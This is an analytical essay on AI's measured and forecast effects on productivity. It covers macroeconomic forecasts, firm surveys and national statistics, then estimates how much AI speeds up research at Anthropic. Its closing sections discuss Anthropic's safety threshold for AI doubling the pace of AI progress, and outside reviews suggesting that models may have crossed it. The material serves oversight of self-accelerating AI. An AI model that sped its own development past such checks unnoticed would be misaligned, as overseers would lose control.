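The most serious objection to Acemoglu's forecast is that the formula counts only savings on work people already do. A new product counts for nothing, and a new drug counts only if it makes an existing task cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels, above all research. If deep learning made research more productive, it could double productivity growth. An increase from 1% to 2% a year would add about 10% to productivity over ten years, about 15 times Acemoglu's total.

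Jones, in *AI and Economic Growth*, explains that research differs from other work because a new idea, such as the design of a solar panel, can make any number of workers more productive, whereas giving a million workers computers takes a million computers. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but raised its growth rate only until everyone had one. Technologies that lead to many further innovations keep growth higher for longer.

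Aghion and Bunel accept that their forecast leaves out the production of ideas and may therefore be a lower bound. But they note that research has bottlenecks too. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them. They also say their forecast could be too high, because the large technology firms already control much of the data and computing that AI needs and could keep out new companies that might otherwise turn it into products.

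### Scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds very little by 2030. They describe three scenarios but don't assign probabilities to them. The gains in the table are relative to an economy without AI.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
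| Cut in cost where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Stock of ideas | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

The TFP gains come from almost the same formula as Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario it gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the log reduction in cost. The full model, with σ = 0.5, gives slightly less. GDP rises more than TFP because firms also invest in more capital, including computers for the automated work. Even the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's total about four years early. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work, the share that Aghion and Bunel expected by 2034, and saves more on each piece of it.

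AI adds little to the stock of ideas because the model sets research as a share of GDP. That share is 3.5% in 2024 and rises slowly afterward, and it is the same with or without AI, so AI increases research only as much as it increases GDP. If GDP is 5% higher, the growth rate of ideas rises by at most 5%, for example from 1% a year to 1.05%. New ideas also get harder to find as the stock grows. Even if research stayed at the level it reaches in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas would eventually be only about 10% higher, and getting there would take decades.

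A much larger effect is possible if AI speeds up research more than other work. With Korinek and colleagues' parameters, an immediate and lasting doubling of research effort would raise TFP by about 7% in ten years, as much as Aghion and Bunel's entire forecast. The growth of ideas would double at first and still be about 45% faster after ten years than without AI. The objection to Acemoglu's forecast therefore matters a lot if AI can double what researchers achieve, but little if it helps them only as much as it helps everyone else.

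Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound, partly because better ideas in their model do not lead to better AI. They include any gain from AI improving itself in the assumed cut in cost. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes self-improving AI as the likely driver of the extreme scenario, so Korinek and colleagues assume the most important part of that scenario rather than derive it. Their model also largely leaves out new products. New tasks can appear for people whose old ones AI has taken over, but these tasks add no extra value to output.

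All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and their GDP paths differ by only a few tenths of a percent before then. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so weak output growth so far is compatible with all three.

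## Firm surveys and national productivity data to late 2026

AI had raised total factor productivity (TFP) by only 0.25% to 0.38% by mid-2026, judging by estimates of how much people use it. That is about a tenth of a percentage point for each year since ChatGPT's release. Gains that small are hard to detect in national statistics, which can swing by several points from one quarter to the next, so economists have also asked companies directly.

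### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys of about 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and other managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% of the firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*). About two-thirds of the executives used AI, but only for about an hour and a half a week, and a quarter did not use it at work.

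Such light use could not have had a large effect. If work goes 1.5 times as fast with AI, an hour and a half of use a week saves 45 minutes, or about 2% of a 40-hour week. If a quarter of that time goes into work that customers pay for, output rises by about 0.5%. An executive would hardly notice a gain of that size among the usual changes in orders and prices, so some of the "no effect" answers may come from firms with a small gain.

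Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain per worker would therefore come from employing fewer people.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 748 financial executives at US firms between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Most of the executives belonged to a panel that Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks survey every quarter. On average, the executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But their estimates of its effect on revenue and staff numbers imply a smaller gain in revenue per employee, about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in the rest of the economy.

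| | Executives in four countries | US financial executives |
|---|---|---|
| Effect so far | None at nearly 90% of firms over three years | +1.8% in 2025 by their own estimate, 0.4% to 0.8% judging by revenue and staff |
| Expected productivity gain | 1.4% over three years | 3.0% in 2026 alone |
| Expected change in employment | −0.7% over three years | A fall of less than 0.4% in 2026 |

The two sets of answers look hard to reconcile, because if only a tenth of firms had gained anything, those firms would need an average gain of 18% to bring the overall average to 1.8%. But Baslandze and colleagues say that the surveys broadly agree where their questions overlap. Wording may explain part of the difference, since a manager who answers "no effect" to a general question may still give 1% or 2% when asked for a figure.

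Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap between the 1.8% and the revenue figures to delay, because better work takes time to bring in sales, and to improvements in quality that revenue does not yet reflect. Alternatively, the executives may overestimate the gain, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or their staff may spend the time they save on work that brings in no revenue. The panel's members have forecast their own firms' sales and wages accurately, but they can check those forecasts against their accounts, and nobody can check what a firm would have earned without AI. If delay is the reason, the gains the executives perceived in 2025 should appear in revenue during 2026.

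Estimates of how many firms use AI vary even more. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues cite a Census Bureau estimate that 17% of US firms used it in March 2026 and an estimate of 88% in November 2025 from the consulting firm McKinsey. The Census Bureau's sample represents all firms, most of which are small, while McKinsey's consists largely of big corporations. By the end of 2025, half of workers had used AI in their jobs, but only 13% used it daily. In an August 2026 column, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow".

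### The national figures

US output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports. Single quarters are a poor guide because the rate varies so much. It was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, revised from 0.8% (Quartz, 2026).

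Productivity growth is steadier when averaged over longer periods. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco calculates that output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% in the computer boom of 1996 to 2004. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5% to investment and heavier use of staff and equipment, nearly double their earlier contribution. That increase would explain about 0.6 points of the one-point pickup in growth since the 2005 to 2022 period.

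Measured productivity can rise without better technology when firms use their existing workers and equipment more heavily. A restaurant that serves more diners with the same staff and kitchen has higher output per hour, even if nobody works differently. The San Francisco Fed's estimate of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes this effect grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

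*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues published on 12 November 2026, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears to be small so far. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so the paper does not cover the strong third quarter. They still expect large and lasting gains later.

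The timing of the pickup is good evidence about what started it, but weaker evidence about what sustains it. Growth that began in 2023 for other reasons could depend partly on AI by 2026 if those causes have faded.

### Whether exposed industries gained more

If AI were behind the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries best placed to use it. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), tests this with six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million Claude conversations. None of the measures predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024, or which slowed their growth in hours worked after 2022.

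Its author, the economist Philip Luck, proposes that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let their workforces shrink, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Growth in hours did slow most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers, even when Luck included the AI measures in the same calculation. Some of this link could be automatic, because an industry whose recorded hours were unusually high in 2021 for any reason would tend to have slower growth in hours afterwards.

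National figures fit the same account. Through 2025, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013 to 2019, while output grew about as fast. Capital input also grew more slowly, but this can still be consistent with the San Francisco Fed's finding on investment, because capital per hour rises faster if growth in hours slows more than growth in capital.

The industry test is weak because detailed industry data stop in 2024, when few people used AI for much of their work. Even someone who expects AI to transform the economy would predict a result close to zero for that year. CSIS acknowledges that the test rules out only effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024.

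Other researchers get a less clear-cut answer. Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimate AI's effect indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, because the US national accounts, which the bureau compiles, have no separate line for AI. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the result is less robust when they change the assumption about when AI became widespread. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, although it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*).

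### The case that AI already shows

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer support study, thinks the national figures already include a gain from AI. He has bet the economist Robert Gordon $400 on productivity growth this decade, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). In early 2026 he estimated that US productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025, and argued that firms were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. Forecasters then expected fourth-quarter GDP to grow at a rate of 3.7%, while revised figures put the year's job gains at only 181,000. If AI were raising productivity, we would expect output to grow strongly with almost no extra workers. The falling hours that Luck attributes to surplus staff could also mean that firms no longer need to hire for work that AI does.

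Later data weakened this reading. The bureau's revised figures, reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, show an average productivity increase of 2.1% for 2025, and output outside farming grew at a rate of just 1.5% in the fourth quarter. Productivity growth of 2.1% is still well above the 1.5% of 2005 to 2022, but the extra growth reflects all causes, not just AI.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, cite their own forthcoming estimate that producing and using software accounts for about half of US labour productivity growth, and for about half of its acceleration after 2017. Industries that produce software make up only about 6% of the economy outside farming, yet they contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in TFP. A small sector can therefore move the national figures, and AI is changing this one fastest. But the acceleration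 began around 2017, so chatbots cannot have started it.

The most recent industry figures are stronger evidence for a new effect. According to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing rose by 13.70% in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.68% a year since 2010. In the whole economy, it rose by 2.17%.

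The sector has only 1.8% of all jobs, but its workers each produced about four times the national average in early 2024, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output in constant prices. Its 13.7% rise would therefore add about one point to national output per worker, nearly half of the total increase. Growth at the sector's usual pace would have added a little under 0.6 points, leaving about 0.4 points that could come from something new. That is several times the 0.1 points a year that the estimates of AI use imply.

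Some of those 0.4 points probably come from selling AI rather than using it. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's sales. A data centre that rents out computing power needs few staff, so its growth raises the sector's output per worker even if the sector's programmers work no faster.

*美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中金在线, reports that a Morgan Stanley note of 6 November 2026 attributed about 83% of US productivity growth to 12 industries highly exposed to AI, while the other 52 grew weakly or shrank. *海外研选日报1109* (2026), on the Chinese site 东方财富网, adds that the gains came mainly from higher output and more capital per worker. This evidence is newer than the CSIS test, but it measures each industry's share of growth, not whether that growth had accelerated. Technology industries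 already contributed far more to growth than their size would suggest before 2022, so their large share doesn't by itself establish that AI caused it.

The small Chinese sellers that Barwick and colleagues studied increased their monthly sales by half when they used AI. The gain is real for these firms, but it may not carry over to the sector. If a tenth of the sellers in a market raised their sales by 50% and took all the extra orders from the others, the others would lose 5.6% of their sales and the market's total output wouldn't change. In the US survey, firms that used AI to develop products or reach customers also reported larger revenue gains, and some of that revenue may have come from competitors.

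### Computers and the J-curve

When Solow made his remark about computers in 1987, US productivity growth had been weak for more than a decade, having fallen from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1%. Growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and economists have since argued over why it took so long. Baslandze and colleagues review work by Fernald and Ramnath, who found that total factor productivity accelerated in the 1990s and suggested that the acceleration may have come in industries that reorganised to use the new technology.

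In May 2026, economists at the San Francisco Fed compared the present with the mid-1990s. Labour productivity has risen while total factor productivity has hardly grown, a pattern that also emerged around 1996. Workers then had better tools, but firms had not yet learned to use them well. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the economy may be in the early stages of a boom that will become clear only in retrospect.

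CSIS disputes the comparison. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and hours were rising even before the boom, from 1987 to 1995. Since 2022, productivity has risen because hours have grown more slowly, as happened after the recession of 2009. The comparison is also with a technology that economists already know raised productivity, but TFP would be just as flat in the early years of a technology that never did.

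A delay can arise through a productivity J-curve, named for a line that dips before it climbs. The curve comes from the unrecorded investment in redesigning work described earlier. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It moves some of them to redesigning its work around AI, and each person-year of this redesign raises every worker's output by 0.8% of the original level from the following year.

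| Year | Workers redesigning | Units made | Measured growth | Growth if the redesign counts as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | −5% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 93.6 | −1.5% | +4% |
| 3 | 5 | 106.4 | +13.7% | +7.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 116 | +9% | +3.6% |

The last column values the redesign at what those workers would otherwise have produced. Measured growth is too low in the first two years and too high in the next two, but both columns reach the same 16% total. An economist looking at the firm in year 2 would conclude that AI had made it less productive.

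The J-curve could hide a large gain today only if firms were already spending heavily on reorganising, and the executive survey suggests that most are not. A US firm with the sample's median revenue of $46 million and median planned AI spending of $35,000 would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on AI in 2026. Dividing average planned spending by average revenue gives about 0.24%, but the largest companies dominate those averages. Even if firms spent five times as much on reorganising as on AI itself, the unrecorded investment would be only about 0.4% to 1.2% of revenue.

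Bontadini and colleagues interpret their estimates as a sign that firms have invested too little in reorganising. If so, the J-curve has barely begun, and the statistics are not missing a gain, because firms have not yet made the investment that would produce one.

### What the accounts miss

National accounts can also misstate gains that have already happened. If a firm buys a stock-control program for $5 million, statisticians count the purchase as investment, which is part of GDP. If it instead pays $5 million for a cloud subscription and uses AI to build the program, they count the payment as a running cost, like electricity, and GDP is $5 million lower. This lowers measured growth only while such payments are rising as a share of the economy.

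Bontadini and colleagues also find that price indexes miss much of the improvement in AI. Suppose a company's sales of AI services rise by 50% while the price of a given capability halves. The company has supplied three times as much, but an index that misses the fall in price records only 50% more. When other firms buy the service to make their own products, their inputs are understated too, so the error shifts measured productivity from the seller to the buyers. The error affects measured productivity for the whole economy only when the services are sold to households, sold abroad or counted as investment.

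Some gains fall outside GDP. Rogelberg describes a Stanford study of browsing records from 200,000 US households, which found that generative AI made online chores such as job hunting and travel planning 76% to 176% more efficient. People spent the time they saved with friends or watching television, which may have improved their lives but did not raise measured output.

Measurement errors can also make productivity look too high. Bove describes a study of 200 employees at a technology company in which people who saved time with AI filled it with other work and ended up working longer. If official statistics miss those extra hours, they will count the resulting output as a productivity gain.

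### Four explanations and what they predict

Economists therefore have four explanations for the gap between task-level gains and the national figures, which lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Firms that use AI heavily | National productivity as use grows |
|---|---|---|
| Too little use | Already produce clearly more | Rises in step with use |
| Too early | Gain little at first, then pull ahead even if use stays the same | Rises late, then faster than use |
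| Mismeasured | Improve in ways that official output figures omit | Rises little until statisticians change their methods |
| Small true effect | Save time but sell little more | Rises little, whatever statisticians do |

Of the four explanations, too little use is the best supported. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) argues that AI can be expected to have a minimal effect on the whole economy while adoption remains low. But low adoption cannot explain small gains among people who already use AI heavily. The GitHub developers wrote many times as much code with AI, but their releases rose far less. Their results fit better with a small true effect, or with one that other steps in the work still limit.

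Delayed gains are hard to tell apart from a small true effect in the early years, because in either case even heavy users would gain little. Researchers could follow firms that reorganised around AI in 2025 and compare their output in 2028 with that of similar firms that only bought subscriptions. The gap should widen after the reorganisation is finished if the gains are delayed, and stay small if the true effect is small.

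If mismeasurement is hiding a productivity gain, better data should reveal it. To test this, statisticians could count the capacity that firms build through cloud services as investment, then check whether the industries that spend most on AI look more productive. A correction that raised measured output equally in every industry would provide little evidence about AI's effect.

National productivity data can show whether AI is raising productivity only if the effect becomes large. In the modest scenario from Anthropic's economists, AI raises TFP by 0.7% by the start of 2030, which adds about a tenth of a point a year from now on. The first revision to productivity growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 was larger than that, lowering the year-over-year figure from 2.8% to 2.5%. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1%, or about 0.8 points a year, which would be visible even in imperfect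 data unless a recession or boom hid it.

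## What an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implies for research speed

Gains too small to appear in national statistics may still show up within a company, which can count what its staff produce each day. Anthropic published such counts in June 2026. Its staff build AI models, so if AI makes them much more productive, better AI arrives sooner and may speed them up again. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

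### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere, the article uses 2021 to 2025 as its baseline, a period that includes months when output had already begun to rise.

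Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It also says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should exclude much of the work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

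### From code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July 2026 what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. An uplift of 3 means that AI helps a researcher as much as doing everything three times as fast would, including thinking and meetings. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

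Kwa starts with σ = 1, where researchers divide their time between coding and other work as they did before AI. If AI helps only with coding, they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work. Their total output then rises by a factor of M^s, where M is the multiple by which code output rises and s is the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets s at one half, roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable, which gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

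For other values of σ, researchers change how much time they spend on code, so M differs from g, the speed-up on coding. M equals g multiplied by the new share of time spent coding and divided by the old share. Combining this with the formula for the programmer's week gives

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic has published M but not g, so for each σ, Kwa calculates the g that would produce eight times the code, and then the uplift U. The last column below is based on g = 8 instead.

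| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Time spent coding afterwards | Uplift if code output rose eightfold | Uplift if coding speed rose eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 | 5.7 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so an eightfold rise in code requires an enormous speed-up, which frees many hours for other work. When code is a good substitute, they move nearly all their time to coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift barely changes with σ in the fourth column because code output already reflects how researchers rearranged their time. It more than doubles in the fifth because coding speed does not reflect this.

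That stability is partly luck, because eight is close to the value of M at which σ has little effect on U. For σ near 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², about 7.4. If code per engineer had risen twentyfold, the same calculation would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2.

The estimate depends far more on the share of time that coding took. The uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa says he is very unsure of the share, and developers in general spend only about 20% to 40% of their week writing code. Researchers may well count debugging and launching experiments as coding too, but nobody has published Anthropic's records of how staff spent their time before AI.

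Kwa also assumes that AI does nothing for the other half of the work. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2. Anthropic's tests suggest that AI can help somewhat with this work. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unproductive path, and asked various models what to do next. A separate Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

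### How much of the new code counts

Kwa gets an uplift of 2.8 by treating every line of code as equal to a line from before AI. He first relaxes this assumption by letting AI speed up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, if routine code took half of coding time before AI and now goes 23 times as fast, he assumes high-stakes code goes 2.8 times as fast, the cube root of 23. The uplift is then 2.5, and it ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the mixes of routine and high-stakes code he finds plausible.

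AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed issues both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a shaky central value. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code, which lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to 8 times. The argument is reasonable if each model is about as wordy as the last, but Kwa notes that researchers who produce more code than they can read may also let it grow longer.

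Some of the code may be barely useful, like the Cadillac tasks in METR's dispute with Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. He thinks low-value code alone could keep the uplift below 2 only if researchers were working more than 20 times as fast on code 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code.

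His formula also assumes that researchers divide their time well. Suppose σ is 1, so the best plan is still to spend half the week on code, but researchers spend 70% of it on code because they enjoy coding with AI. The company still records eight times the code, but other work falls to 60% of its old level, and the uplift is 2.2 instead of 2.8.

Kwa thinks each problem alone would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, and settles on about 2.5. But several modest corrections can together have the same effect. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and a quarter of it is worthless, the eightfold rise becomes fourfold and the uplift is exactly 2. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who worked on both METR trials, would put the real rise in code closer to 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also thinks no single measure can settle the matter, and questions which people the average covers.

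The figure counts everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so it could rise if occasional contributors stopped, though Kwa thinks this unlikely. A more serious concern is that Anthropic also builds products for customers, and if much of the new code went into those, the research teams' uplift would be lower.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently reached a guess close to Rush's. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published after Anthropic reported the fourfold poll result, puts the uplift, with low confidence, at about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering alone. It also argues that the poll's wording may have blurred different measures, such as how much longer this week's tasks would take without AI and how many times faster staff would have to work to manage without it.

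### Whether the estimates of σ conflict

Kwa uses the same figures to put a lower bound on σ. At σ = 0, an eightfold rise in code output would be impossible, because if coding took half the time before, even instant coding could only double output. He thinks it reasonable to assume that coding has become less than 23 times as fast and still takes more than 17% of the time, which according to the table means σ is at least 0.5. The study of GitHub developers, however, estimated σ at 0.25. At that value, Anthropic's engineers would have to code about 270 times as fast as before and spend 1.5% of their time on it.

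The two studies estimate different elasticities. Demirer and colleagues estimated how well extra lines or files can substitute for human effort at the next step of producing software, holding that effort fixed. Kwa's σ measures how well code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, after the researcher has rearranged their week. People can usually substitute more easily when they can reorganise their work, so a higher σ in Kwa's setting is unsurprising.

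The GitHub study and Anthropic also count code at different stages. The study's estimate relies heavily on the losses between lines and files, whereas Anthropic counts only merged code, which has already passed that step and review. Applying the GitHub formula to Anthropic's eightfold rise would give only about 9% more finished software, but the formula would discount for losses that the merged count already excludes. A researcher's script can also be useful without being part of a release.

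Correcting for wordy and low-value code also weakens Kwa's bound. Under his condition that coding still takes at least 17% of the time, σ must be at least 0.38 if real code rose 4.4-fold, but only at least 0.2 if it rose 2.5-fold. Someone who accepts Rush's discount can therefore also accept the GitHub estimate.

The 17% condition is hard to check because it depends on what counts as coding. One Anthropic employee wrote in an internal discussion that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Coding may realistically take 3.5% of the week if it means typing or instructing Claude, but the share could be well above 17% if it includes reading Claude's output. Kwa suggests measuring how Anthropic's staff now divide their time. A coding share close to the old one would suggest a σ near 1, and a much smaller share would suggest a lower σ.

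Anthropic's account of its work suggests that code and other work are complements to some degree. Human review of code has become a bottleneck, and staff have more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every change. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai, leaving the rest for people or tests to find.

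### From researcher uplift to R&D speed-up

Researchers also need computing power, usually shortened to compute, to run experiments. R&D speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the pace of research overall, is therefore smaller than researcher uplift. Kwa converts one to the other with a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research pace = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

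With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 raises the pace about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

Redwood's calculation has another step that Kwa leaves out. The rule describes only progress from better algorithms and other software. Redwood guesses that this accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and that the rest comes from training models with more compute, which faster researchers do not change. With an uplift of 2.8, overall AI progress is then only about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3), and doubling its pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, so 5.3 is the better figure to compare with it.

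Redwood is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour as well:

| Exponent on labour | Software progress at an uplift of 2.8 | All AI progress at an uplift of 2.8 | Uplift that doubles all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | 3.7 |

Uncertainty about the exponents therefore matters at least as much as the argument over lines of code. According to Redwood, the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a doubling at an uplift of about 8.

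### How far compute limits research

Greenblatt's rule also assumes that labour and compute have a σ of 1, so that enough extra labour can always make up for limited compute. If the two are complements, extra labour can speed up research only to a certain point. The table below keeps his 0.55 as the weight on labour and changes only σ, with compute held fixed.

| σ between labour and compute | Software progress at an uplift of 2.8 | At an uplift of 10 | At unlimited uplift | Uplift that doubles software progress |
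|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 11 |
| 1 | 1.8 times | 3.5 times | no limit | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 times | 4.8 times | no limit | 3.1 |

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this σ in 2025 from data on four leading AI developers, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the simpler one, labour and compute readily replace each other. They are complements in the other model, which accounts for experiments needing more compute as the leading AI systems grow.

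The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace full-scale ones. If they can, researchers with more time can save compute by designing smaller tests and stopping bad ones early. If every idea has to be tried at full scale, extra ideas only lengthen the queue. An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to each side. In April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week had recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision, and the agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

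Redwood quotes Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (its report on the model's tests and risks), where Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift is the fourfold poll result, that means an uplift of about 40. Redwood is very sceptical, since by its own rule an uplift of 40 would speed up progress more than fivefold. Anthropic's figure would make sense if σ between labour and compute were about 0.55. Redwood urges Anthropic to publish its modelling or have outsiders review it.

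Compute also grows. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even without help from AI. Kwa finds this alarming because Anthropic's threshold counts only the speed-up that comes from AI. If compute for experiments rose eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, software progress would be about five times as fast by the time the threshold was met.

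### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic set out the threshold in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. Hiring more people or buying more compute also speeds up progress, so Anthropic wants to isolate the part due to AI. It expects that doubling progress would take far more than doubling each person's output.

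The card, as Kwa quotes it, described the speed-up from AI as "well short of" a lasting doubling. He thinks this is compatible with his estimate, because Anthropic was describing R&D speed-up and he was describing researcher uplift. Redwood's extra step makes the two more compatible by turning his 2.8 into an overall speed-up of about 1.5. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a judgement that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It also surveyed 18 staff, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. METR (2026) had little confidence in a similar survey behind Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

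*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa also describes a private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

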